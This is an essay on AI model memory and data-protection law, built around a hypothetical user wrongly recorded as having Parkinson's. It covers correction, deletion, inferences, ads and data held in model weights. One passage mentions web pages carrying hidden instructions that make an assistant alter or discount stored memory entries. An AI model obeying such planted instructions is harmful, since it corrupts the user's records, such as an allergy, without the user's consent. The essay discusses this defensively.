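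The researchers also tried conversations that contained nothing about the user. These still increased agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversations were far longer than one saved entry, but the result is a good reason to add a third version to the test, in which a neutral sentence such as "Ana has a library card" replaces the diagnosis. If the neutral sentence changed the walking routes as much as the diagnosis did, the diagnosis would not explain the change.

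In a separate experiment, students rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their views. The students' conversation history made no significant difference overall. But when a model could accurately infer a student's politics from that history, its explanations moved closer to the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Memory can therefore affect people differently even when they ask identical questions, and an average across users might hide a large effect on Ana.

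For this study, the researchers made the memory profiles themselves and supplied them directly to the models. CJR's article describes the study as comparing models "with and without memory enabled", which might suggest that they switched ChatGPT's memory on and off. The study is good evidence that a memory profile can change a model's advice, but weaker evidence about how much any company's memory feature does so. The companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently. CJR noted in April 2026 that nobody had directly tested how personalisation affects the way assistants present news.

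Ana would struggle to notice this kind of influence. A flat route looks odd to someone who likes mountains, but an answer that takes her side in an argument wouldn't seem unusual. Even if Sources listed her memory profile below the answer, she couldn't tell that the assistant might have disagreed with her without the profile.

### Uses beyond answering

The GDPR requires a company to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. That duty concerns purposes in general, and a company can usually fulfil it with a notice. The "later uses" field would show Ana what had happened to her own entry, so it should cover every use the company makes of the entry. Advertising is perhaps the use people least expect for a note about their health.

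OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system may use memories and recent chats to choose an ad if the user has both memory and ad personalisation switched on. Advertisers receive only overall figures, such as total views or clicks. An "About this ad" option explains why a user is seeing an ad, and the settings can show which topics OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant. Users can also stop ads from drawing on chats and memory while keeping memory for ordinary answers.

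These explanations start from the ad. If Ana saw one for walking poles, she could ask why, but OpenAI doesn't describe any way to open the Parkinson's entry and see which ads it had influenced. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health. That rule covers where ads appear, but OpenAI doesn't state on its help page whether a stored health entry can influence an ad beside a conversation about holidays.

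ChatGPT ads reached Europe in August 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* quotes OpenAI's promise that "to begin, ads will not be personalised". But OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) already provides for personalised ads based on past chats, if the user consents. For generic ads, OpenAI uses the current chat, location, time of day and device type, relying on its legitimate interests, a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The common claim that ChatGPT doesn't use chat histories for advertising is therefore true only of generic ads, as Cornelißen points out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026).

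On 1 October 2026, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), publicly warned about the data protection risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. Two weeks earlier, the vzbv, a federation of German consumer organisations, had won a case against Snap in the Cologne Regional Court over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. People had to tap "Okay" on a notice before they first used My AI. Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, reports that the notice listed ads among the ways Snap might use what they typed to personalise their experience.

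Föhlisch reports that the court in *LG Köln* required a company to get explicit consent before processing sensitive data from a chatbot, even if users volunteer it. Pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly to Ana, who never volunteered a diagnosis of her own. A general notice about personalisation would be a poor basis for using that diagnosis to sell her walking poles.

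A complete list of later uses would also include model training, human review and safety checks. OpenAI says, for example, that switching memory off doesn't stop the limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. There may be good reasons to delay telling someone about a particular safety check, but the record could at least include a note that such uses exist.

Some data may leave the service through the normal operation of its website. KREMER LEGAL's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026), a law firm's summary of research by the IMDEA Networks Institute, covers nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On three of the nine websites, automatically generated chat summaries reached third parties. For Ana, even a summary as short as "Exercises for Parkinson's tremor" would reveal the subject of her question. A provenance record that tracked only the memory store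 would miss this, because the summary comes from the chat without passing through her saved entries.

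## Letting people dispute, correct and delete stored data

Once Ana has found the entry "Ana has Parkinson's disease" and the message it came from, she can explain exactly what is wrong. She still depends on the company to consider her objection and to find everywhere else the mistake has spread. Correcting that entry may not be enough, because the assistant can write the same false claim again from the same chat.

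### Steps in handling a dispute

A full procedure has seven steps. An edit button, which lets Ana rewrite or delete the line herself, covers only some of them.

| Step | What the company does with Ana's objection | Does an edit button cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receive it | Records which entry she disputes and her reason, "I was asking about my father" | It takes her new wording but not her reason |
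| Restrict use | Stops copying the entry into the model's input until it has decided | Yes, if the old line disappears at once |
| Check the source | Compares the entry with her question about tremor and the earlier messages about her father | No |
| Decide | Corrects or deletes the entry, adds her statement to it, or refuses | Ana decides for herself |
| Apply the change everywhere | Finds the same claim in her profile and in any entries that grew out of it | No, unless the software links the copies |
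| Report the outcome | Tells her what it changed, where and why | No |
| Offer review | Lets her take a refusal to a member of staff who can overrule it | No |

The button is enough for a wrong favourite band, but the diagnosis calls for the full procedure.

The GDPR supports most of this procedure. Under Article 18, Ana can require the company to restrict its use of the entry while it verifies the facts. In a memory store, the company might only need to leave one line out of the model's input. If the company refuses her request, Article 12 requires it to give reasons within a month and to tell her that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

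Human review has less legal support. The GDPR's right to human intervention covers only significant automated decisions, so a company could let software settle the whole dispute. A reasonable compromise would be to let software accept the clear cases and have staff review the refusals. The reviewer should see only the linked messages and their immediate context, so that Ana doesn't have to show a stranger her whole chat history to correct one sentence.

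The company also needs a rule about proof. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) explains that a company must be able to show that its data are accurate, but a person who demands a correction must also supply evidence. In a 2025 case about a refugee's gender in a Hungarian register, the Court of Justice limited this burden to evidence that an authority could reasonably ask for. Ana's chat should easily be enough, because it begins with her father's diagnosis. If the company never recorded a source, it has no evidence to contradict her and should delete the entry.

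### Disputing an inference

Many entries are harder to check than whether Ana has Parkinson's. In a hypothetical case, she spends several evenings asking the system whether to apply for a promotion in another city, and at one point writes, "What if I'm not good enough?" She doesn't apply. The system stores "fears failure in career decisions", and its career advice becomes more cautious. Ana objects that she stayed because her father needs her, but nobody can look up which explanation is right.

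Two judgments of the Court of Justice (CJEU) are relevant to her case. Both concern the directive that preceded the GDPR and defined personal data in much the same way. In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), three applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to read the "minute" on their case, an internal document in which a case officer explains a draft decision. The immigration service used to release minutes on request. It stopped in 2009, partly because officers had begun to write down less of their discussion, and then gave applicants only a summary of their personal data.

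The judges ruled that facts such as an applicant's name, religion and language were personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself was not, because it was information about how the authority had applied the law. Applicants could check the facts behind the analysis, but they couldn't use data protection law to correct the analysis itself. The authority therefore only had to give them a full and intelligible summary of the facts, although the GDPR now explicitly requires a copy of the data.

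A company might argue that "fears failure in career decisions" is its own analysis in the same sense, but the comparison is weak because the entry describes Ana, not how a rule applies to her. Any notes the model produced before writing the entry would be a closer match, for example a passage weighing her repeated questions against her decision not to apply. Under *YS*, she could obtain the facts about herself in those notes, but perhaps not the reasoning that connects them.

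The CJEU took a broader view of personal data in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same exam four times. The accountancy institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection authority agreed that a script wasn't normally personal data. The court ruled that personal data include opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person, so both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments counted.

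Ana's career entry meets all three tests, although meeting one would be enough. It describes her, the company keeps it to tailor advice to her, and it changes that advice. After *Nowak*, a company would struggle to argue that the GDPR doesn't cover it.

Nowak couldn't use data protection law to correct his wrong exam answers, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data and an exam is meant to reveal what a candidate doesn't know. But the CJEU gave three examples of real inaccuracy: someone mixes up two candidates' scripts, part of a script goes missing, or a comment doesn't reflect what the examiner thought. Candidates might also have a right to erasure once nobody can challenge the result any more.

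The false diagnosis resembles the mixed-up scripts, since the system recorded the father's illness under his daughter's name. The career entry could resemble either of the other two examples. Perhaps the system never took account of the chat in which Ana explained that her father needed her. Or perhaps its first note was "unsure about one job", and a later rewrite of her profile turned this into a general fear. But if the system had all the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, *Nowak* is less help to her. She could still argue for erasure, for example because the company no longer needs the entry now that the vacancy has closed.

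Legal scholars disagree about how far correction can go. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, concluded in 2019 that people cannot use data protection law to correct an organisation's assessment of them, even if it is objectively wrong, although later judgments might allow it in some cases. People would have to use whatever appeal procedure exists, and an assistant's memory, unlike most exams, may not have one. PANELFIT's *Right to Rectification*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, likewise limits the right to "objective and factual data".

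Häuselmann and Custers reject this reading. Article 16 of the GDPR covers inaccurate personal data and makes no exception for inferences. They argue that the judges limited correction only to prevent absurd results, such as candidates rewriting their exam answers. In 2018, European regulators also advised that people can correct both the data used to build a profile and the conclusions drawn from it. The broader interpretation seems better, because the narrower one would let a company keep a false statement simply because its software generated it.

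Zuiderveen Borgesius and Hallinan (2020), in *Opinions can be incorrect! In our opinion*, argue that the GDPR's accuracy principle also applies to opinions. In *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they define an opinion as facts about someone plus an "interpretative framework" that turns them into new, probable facts. This definition suggests how a company could check an opinion. In Ana's case, the facts are that she asked repeatedly, expressed doubt and didn't apply, and the framework is an assumption that people who behave this way are afraid of failing.

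Ana can accept the facts but dispute the assumption by adding a fact the system lacked, that her father needs care. The company then only has to recognise that this explains the evidence at least as well, which leaves the entry without enough support. It doesn't have to decide whether she is a fearful person.

Proof is still a problem if a company insists on it. Häuselmann and Custers conclude from the case law that people must support a correction with objectively verifiable evidence, which they point out nobody can provide for a feeling. Only Ana can confirm what she felt, and she can do so only by making another statement. The company's guess may be no more objective. Häuselmann and Custers cite a study in which eight commercial programs for reading emotions from faces were right only 48% to 62% of the time. Inferring emotions from text is a different task, but a company shouldn't assume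 that its model does it well.

Under a strict standard of proof, guesses that nobody can disprove would therefore stay stored. Ana's denial should be reason enough to delete the entry, as it is when a person denies a health claim. She may be wrong about herself, but an assistant that works for her has little reason to insist that the entry is right.

If the company refuses, Article 16 lets her add a statement to complete the record. In a memory store, the entry itself would have to include her statement, for example "hesitated over a promotion; says this was for family reasons". If the company stored her statement separately, the software could keep copying the guess into the model's input without it.

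A company might also try to solve the problem by labelling the entry as an opinion. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Opinions and Data Protection* distinguishes a subjective impression, such as thinking that someone looked angry, from a belief about a fact, such as believing that someone is a compulsive liar. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Are opinions about someone personal data?*, a record that clearly labels an opinion as one may need only a clarification, or no correction at all. The entry "The assistant guessed that Ana fears failure" would be accurate, but the model would still read the guess before advising her, so she might have a stronger case if she argued that the company doesn't need the guess.

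### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would apply to opinions and predictions as well as facts. It would cover "high-risk inferences", which are those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are both hard to verify and used in important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge an inference about themselves and supply more information.

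For the label "fears failure in career decisions", the company would have to explain why it is acceptable to infer someone's fears from questions about one job. It would also need to show why career advice requires a psychological label, when "decided against a promotion in another city" would probably be just as useful. Finally, it would need some evidence that such labels are reliable, such as how often people agree with them.

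The rule would apply to the entry if invading privacy is enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer that approach but leave open whether an inference should have to meet both conditions. If both were required, the rule would not apply to the entry unless, say, a recruiter relied on it.

German law set a precedent in 2010 by requiring credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, but that provision is no longer in force. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that companies could resist the new right by invoking trade secrets, intellectual property or their freedom to run a business.

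Häuselmann and Custers doubt that the right would solve the problem of proof, because a company can easily claim that its methods are accurate and reliable. Independent testing could expose a poor method, but it couldn't settle whether Ana in particular was afraid.

The right also wouldn't guarantee Ana a correction. Wachter and Mittelstadt deliberately leave the final decision with the company, so that people can't dictate how others judge them. This is reasonable for a lender, which has its own money at stake, but much less reasonable for an assistant whose stated purpose is to help her.

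A credit agency knows what its software will infer, so it can justify a score before using it, but a language model can write almost any sentence about a person, and nobody can justify every possible entry in an AI's memory beforehand. The company could instead set rules for whole kinds of inference, such as recording what users decide but never its guesses about why.

### Where the correction has to go

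Suppose the company accepts Ana's objection to the diagnosis. Deleting the entry would be safer than reassigning it to her father, because he hasn't consented to the company storing his diagnosis. At most, the company could keep a note that her question concerned someone else. It then has to trace the mistake through all the data it can read.

| Place | What should change | How the mistake can survive |
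|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | Delete the diagnosis and the entry about limited mobility that followed from it | The second entry doesn't mention Parkinson's, so a search for that word misses it |
| Derived profile | Rewrite it from the remaining sources | "Staying active with a health condition" paraphrases the claim |
| Past chats | Leave Ana's messages as she wrote them, but attach the note to her question about tremor | The system reads the question again, or finds an old reply that mentions "your Parkinson's" |
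| Connected files and email | Nothing, because the neurologist's letter correctly names her father | The assistant reads the letter and again assumes that the patient is the account holder |
| Activity logs | Mark the entry as withdrawn and delete its text on schedule | Staff or software treat the old text as current |
| Other organisations | Inform any that received the entry | An insurer keeps its own copy |

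The table leaves out model weights, which need other methods.

The last row has a legal basis in Article 19 of the GDPR, which requires the company to tell each recipient about a correction or deletion unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must also tell Ana who the recipients are if she asks. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that recipients may go on using an inference after whoever made it has deleted it. If the assistant had already put the false diagnosis on an insurance form, Ana would probably have to contact the insurer too.

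### How a deleted entry comes back

Suppose Ana deletes the entry on Monday but keeps the chat because it contains useful advice for her father. On Tuesday night, the process that updates her profile rereads the chat, finds the question about tremor and writes a new sentence about managing Parkinson's. The software has repeated its earlier mistake without malfunctioning, because its input was the same.

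If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT "may create new remembered information from chats that remain in your history", according to OpenAI. To remove something completely, the company advises users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove it from everywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

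OpenAI doesn't specify an order for these deletions, but the order matters when a profile updates itself. If Ana deletes the profile sentence first, the system may rebuild it before she reaches the chat. A safer sequence would be:

1. Save a copy of the entry and the messages behind it, in case she needs evidence later.
2. Turn memory off, if the settings still let her edit entries while it is off.
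3. Delete the sources, including archived chats and files, and disconnect any app that contains the information.
4. Delete the saved entry, any later entries that depend on it, and the matching part of the summary.
5. Allow time for the deletions to take effect, turn memory on again and check what the summary contains.

Ana should make the correction on the settings page if she can. Telling the assistant "I don't have Parkinson's" in an ordinary chat creates another conversation that links her name to the disease. A ChatGPT temporary chat wouldn't help either, because it can't update memory.

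Ana loses the advice about her father in this sequence. The company could prevent that by keeping the chat and blocking the false inference. It would first stop using the entry, then attach the correction to the original message, delete everything derived from the mistake, and rebuild the profile with the correction in the model's input. It should lift the restriction only after checking that the false claim hasn't returned.

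The block must also be stored, and an instruction such as "Never record that Ana has Parkinson's" would itself link Ana to a disease. Marking the original message "about someone else" reveals less and addresses the cause of the error.

### Deleting, suppressing and switching off

Deletion removes a record, while suppression leaves it in place and limits its use. ChatGPT offers both. OpenAI says the "Don't mention this again" option "reduces future references to the information" but "does not delete the original source". It doesn't promise that the information will stop influencing answers. If Ana chose this option for the diagnosis, ChatGPT might stop mentioning Parkinson's but keep suggesting flat routes, and she would no longer see the mentions that explained why.

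Suppression can still be the right choice. Someone whose father has died might want to keep their chats about the illness without having an assistant bring it up while they plan a holiday. The label should make clear that the information is still stored.

Deleting a chat "doesn't erase its memories", as OpenAI put it in 2024, and deleting a saved memory doesn't remove the same information from past conversations.

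Switching memory off stops ChatGPT from using memory for personalisation but leaves past chats in place. If users have a separate "Reference chat history" setting and turn off only that, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats and the saved memories. The "Delete and turn off memory" option deletes the remembered information shown in the summary. The summary can leave details out, and users can't tell from the option's description what happens to those details.

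Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants and found that, in most of them, correcting or deleting a memory didn't immediately remove the record. The companion pulse and the assistant GAIA keep old facts beside the current ones. Leon, another assistant, marks a record as deleted but erases it only after a retention period. Ombre Brain, a memory component, lets memories fade according to a formula and then moves them to an archive. Important, emotionally intense or frequently recalled memories last longer, so a memory that a user would rather forget may outlast one they wanted to keep.

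The researchers read the code without running it, and they didn't cover closed products such as ChatGPT. Their findings show which designs exist, not how common they are among the assistants most people use.

Some old facts are worth keeping. If Ana moves house, she may still ask about her previous address, which was true at the time. But the diagnosis was never true, and filing it as a past fact would imply that she once had Parkinson's and recovered. Corrections should distinguish "no longer true" from "never true", and in the second case the software should stop using the old text.

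Corrections may also fail to last. The pulse software prompts the model to revise any record about the user that has stayed unchanged for 30 days, so a corrected entry might change again without anyone asking. The companion Miru's account of its relationship with a user includes how the user responds when it contacts them. A similar system might even store Ana's objection as a new trait, replacing "fears failure" with "gets defensive about work". Companies should keep disputes out of the memory that personalises answers.

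### What people want an assistant to forget

The GDPR's special categories are an incomplete guide to what people want deleted, because they include health but not, in general, a fear of failure. Xu and colleagues developed a broader list from 179 incidents reported in their survey. Three researchers each coded the same 30 incidents independently and agreed on 14 categories. Two of them then sorted the remaining incidents and added a category for stigmatised or taboo activities. No new category appeared after the first 143 incidents.

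The prototype FENCE offers 15 categories of information, including familiar ones such as health as well as negative self-image, emotional vulnerability and career-sensitive information. A stored memory such as "Fears failure in career decisions" could fall under all of the last three. How sensitive a memory is often depends on the detail. For example, someone might not mind an assistant remembering that they work in tech, but might mind it remembering that they are looking for another job while still employed.

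The list may not fit people outside the United States or users who have never thought about what an assistant should forget. It also covers only what people disclosed. An assistant's inferences in the same categories seem at least as sensitive, since the person never chose to share that information.

A company could use such a list to decide which disputed entries to delete without asking for proof. If Ana disputes an entry about her self-image, for example, the company could delete it immediately. It should also confirm what it has done. Some participants who had tried to remove information still wondered whether it was "truly gone", and others did nothing because they didn't know what would work.

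### Disputes by people who are not users

Ana's father can dispute data too. In *Nowak*, the CJEU noted that the same information can be personal data about several people. The examiner's comments in that case related to both the examiner and the candidate. The entry "Ana's father has Parkinson's disease" relates to both him and Ana, so he can challenge it even if she wants to keep it. His case is strong if the company doesn't have his explicit consent.

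The entry may be hard to find because it may not contain his name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to carry out that person's request unless they provide enough information to be identified. He would probably have to name Ana, give the email address she uses for the assistant, and prove that he is her father.

The company also has to consider that someone else might send such a request, such as a former partner posing as a relative to find out whether Ana had been talking about them. Staff could avoid revealing this by checking the account privately, deleting any health claim about the father and replying, whether or not they found one, that the company holds no such entry. This wouldn't satisfy a father who wanted to see the data, and a data protection authority might have to settle his request.

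Ana needs some notice as well, or she may think the missing entry is a fault and give the assistant the same information again. But even a neutral message such as "We removed an entry about another person's health" might let her guess who had complained. No solution protects both of them completely. Companies could avoid many of these disputes by not storing health information about people who aren't users.

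Deletion requests are harder to handle for chats than for entries. Ana's conversation includes her father's diagnosis, but it also records her own worries and the advice she received, and she would lose that record if the company deleted the whole chat at his request. The company could let Ana keep reading the chat but stop the assistant from using it for memory, which would address much of his concern.

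Other objections should succeed only in part. If Ana writes that her manager is a compulsive liar, the entry "Ana thinks her manager is a compulsive liar" accurately records her opinion, so the manager can't have it corrected. But if the system shortens the entry to "Ana's manager is a compulsive liar", it states her opinion as fact, and the manager has good grounds to demand a change.

### Mistaken and malicious corrections

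Making stored data easy to correct also makes it easy to introduce errors. Someone with access to Ana's laptop could delete "allergic to penicillin" from the assistant's memory. A web page might contain hidden instructions to treat the entry as out of date, a method companies have used to plant recommendations. Or Ana might delete the entry herself because she thinks the assistant has confused her with her father again.

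The precautions should depend on the possible harm. A user shouldn't need a password to change a record that they like Nirvana. For an allergy, the company could ask Ana to confirm the change with a password or fingerprint and notify her by email. It should also ignore any correction that comes from a document or web page unless she approves it. Pausing the entry during a dispute might be dangerous, so the assistant could keep warning her about penicillin while noting that she had questioned the allergy.

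An undo option would help people who delete something by mistake, but the company would have to keep the old text for a while. Ana should be able to choose between a final deletion and one she can reverse within a few days. During that time, the software shouldn't use the old text to personalise answers.

Some users will enter false information for their own benefit. A person might tell the assistant to record that they are a nurse, hoping for franker answers about drug doses. The company can store this as the user's claim without treating it as proof of a qualification.

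Two people may also give the company contradictory accounts. If Ana's father denies having Parkinson's and Ana insists that he does, staff have no medical evidence to settle the question, but they can delete the entry without deciding whether he has the disease.

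## Dealing with personal data held in model weights

Everything Ana has disputed so far was text that the company could find and read. A model can also produce claims about her from its weights, without any stored text for the company to look up. Suppose her father once told a local newspaper about living with Parkinson's, several websites copied the interview, and a company trained a model on those pages. A stranger then asks the assistant about Ana by her full name, and it answers that she has Parkinson's. The stranger's account contains nothing about Ana, and deleting the entries saved in her own account wouldn't change the answer.

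### A fact without a record

During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next token in its training texts. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, gives the example of an invented name, "Mia Müller", which a typical system splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model doesn't store the name as a unit. Its weights make "ller" more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" in some contexts, and the same weights also help to produce many unrelated sentences.

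Ana therefore has no line to read, no date or source to check and nothing to edit. The company may still have the newspaper interview in its training data, but deleting it there doesn't change a model already trained on it.

The answer may not even have a source, because a model produces a plausible continuation whether or not its training texts contained much about the person. The claim about Ana could be a garbled version of her father's interview, or the model could have made it up, and the stranger would see the same sentence either way. The difference matters for the remedy, because removing the interview could prevent the mistake only if the mistake came from it.

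### Whether weights are personal data

The Hamburg authority concluded in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data. The Court of Justice has treated exam answers, IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they relate to a particular person or to something that person owns. The authority argued that fragments like "Mü" and "ller" have no such link, and that the learned relationships between them reflect patterns of language. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

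Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce personal details from their training data. The Hamburg authority replied that this usually takes a deliberate attack by experts, who also need the training data to confirm a match. It thought this effort might be disproportionate, or even illegal, and so might not count as a realistic way of identifying anyone. On this view, Ana has no right to see or correct the weights, but she does have rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs, so she could still ask the company to correct or erase the false answer.

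In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that regulators have to decide model by model whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that questions to the model would produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

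The two authorities disagree most about what counts as storage. The Hamburg authority looked for a targeted link to a person inside the model. The EDPB accepts that models usually have no separable records, but considers that information "absorbed" in the parameters can still relate to someone. The EDPB's approach seems better for well-known people. If anyone can get a politician's date of birth from a model just by asking, without an attack, it's hard to argue that the model contains nothing about the politician. The Hamburg view is more persuasive for a detail that a user mentioned once in a chat, because a model is much less likely to reproduce it.

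The law firm VISCHER takes a position between them in *Language models with and without personal data*, which treats the prompt as the means of identification. Whether a model contains personal data in a given application then depends on whether people are reasonably likely to enter a prompt that identifies someone. A public chatbot may well receive questions about Ana, while the same model sorting invoices in a warehouse probably won't.

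The dispute also affects companies that build products on someone else's model. The Hamburg authority considers that unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous and using it involves no personal data. Otherwise, it says, regulators should ask whether the company checked how the developer had trained the model. *Do LLMs actually store data?*, an analysis by another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, warns that such a check would take considerable effort.

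California went further towards accepting that models can contain personal data. In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) described the Hamburg finding as controversial. A month later, California amended the CCPA, effective January 2025, to state that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The amendment suits Ana's case because it focuses on what a system can output, but it doesn't explain how a company should correct or delete personal information in the weights. The CCPA also excludes much publicly available information, which might include her father's interview.

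The Court of Justice still hasn't ruled on model weights. In September 2025 it decided in *EDPS v SRB* that data with people's names replaced by codes may be personal data for one organisation but not for another that can't identify anyone. The case wasn't about AI, but it lends some support to an approach like VISCHER's. The EDPB took the judgment into account in new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

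EU legislators seem unlikely to settle the question soon. The European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, but in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing one (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). If that position survives negotiations with the European Parliament, lawyers will keep arguing about weights under the current definition.

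### Two complaints about ChatGPT's answers

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints that test what people can demand when a model gives false information about them. It filed the first with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person only by blocking other information about them too. noyb asked the authority to investigate, to order OpenAI to answer the person's access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and to fine the company.

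According to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent the complainant a further reply in June 2024, which noyb still considered incomplete. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025 and was still pending that December.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure. Holmen asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two supposed victims was close to the real one. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

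In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" the model (train it further) to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine. To keep the case in Norway, noyb argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model, but the Irish authority took the lead anyway. On 24 November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, and its last logged step was from June 2025.

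A third case, which ended in a settlement, shows more clearly what OpenAI can do. In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands asked for a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used to train any model. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI answered that its training data aren't organised by person and have no index like a search engine's. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but that wouldn't find every mention of someone. It had searched for this person's email address and found nothing. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

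This search covered the training texts, not the weights, and most web pages that mention people don't give their email addresses. The complainant had called an earlier reply unsatisfactory. After OpenAI's last letter, the Irish authority asked the complainant to respond if still dissatisfied, heard nothing and treated the complaint as resolved. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's answer was legally sufficient.

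Regulators have had little success elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

### Whether an invented statement is personal data

Holmen's complaint assumes that the murder story is personal data. This is less obvious than it was for "Ana has Parkinson's disease", a false statement kept in a memory store's file about her. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, points out that the model generates such a story as new content rather than copying a wrong fact from its training data. Whether that content is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual.

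This test gives sensible results in easy cases. If a friend asked for a detective story with Holmen as the murderer, the story would name him, but no reasonable reader would take it as information about him. ChatGPT's reply to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" was written as a biography and included true details, so someone in Trondheim could have believed it. The test is harder to apply when a user asks for a "realistic" news report and then forwards it without including the prompt.

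OpenAI warns that its output may not accurately reflect real people, but readers can't tell from the warning which sentences are wrong. This weakens the argument that, because users know chatbots make mistakes, fabrications shouldn't be treated as personal data. noyb treats the warning as an admission that the model can't meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement. That slightly overstates the requirement, since the GDPR demands every reasonable step to correct errors, not perfect accuracy.

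Holmen's right to have the saved answer corrected or deleted seems fairly secure. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 recognises that people may obtain "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model, because the model infers statistically. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) state that when developers expect a model to output personal data, that output should comply with the accuracy principle. Even the Hamburg authority would let people correct a chatbot's output. It's much less clear whether anyone has to change the model so that it doesn't produce another false story.

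### Changing the answer but not the model

The quickest remedy is an output filter, software that checks a reply before the user sees it. The company could block any answer that links Ana's name to a disease. But a filter that matches her name would miss "the daughter of the man in the interview", and one broad enough to catch that phrase might also block harmless answers, including those about other people called Ana. Like a block on a false memory entry, a stored rule naming both Ana and Parkinson's would itself link her to the disease. A general rule against stating private individuals' health conditions would protect her without naming her.

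A filter works only where the company runs it. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can run it without the developer's filter.

The EDPB's draft guidelines rely partly on a Court of Justice judgment that gave search engines some flexibility over sensitive data. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) objects that a search engine can remove a result for one person and check that it has gone, while the developer of a trained model can only filter the model's output. The comparison is fair. A search engine doesn't delete the original web page either, but it has a specific link to remove, which is the important difference.

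EU governments now seem prepared to accept filtering when deletion isn't possible. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that their October position would require companies to delete any sensitive data they find left over from training. If that is technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the outputs and away from third parties. This isn't law yet, and the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The same text would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the basis of their legitimate interests. noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) criticises the text's safeguards as duties that companies already have.

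Another remedy is retrieval, in which the software looks up information and adds it to the model's input. This works well for a politician's date of birth, because a reliable source exists. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT after Holmen's question, and noyb accepts that this may have made the false story less likely to return. The model can still fail to use the retrieved information, or answer without searching. There may also be nothing to retrieve about a private person, and Ana shouldn't have to publish a statement about her health to provide a source.

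### Changing the weights

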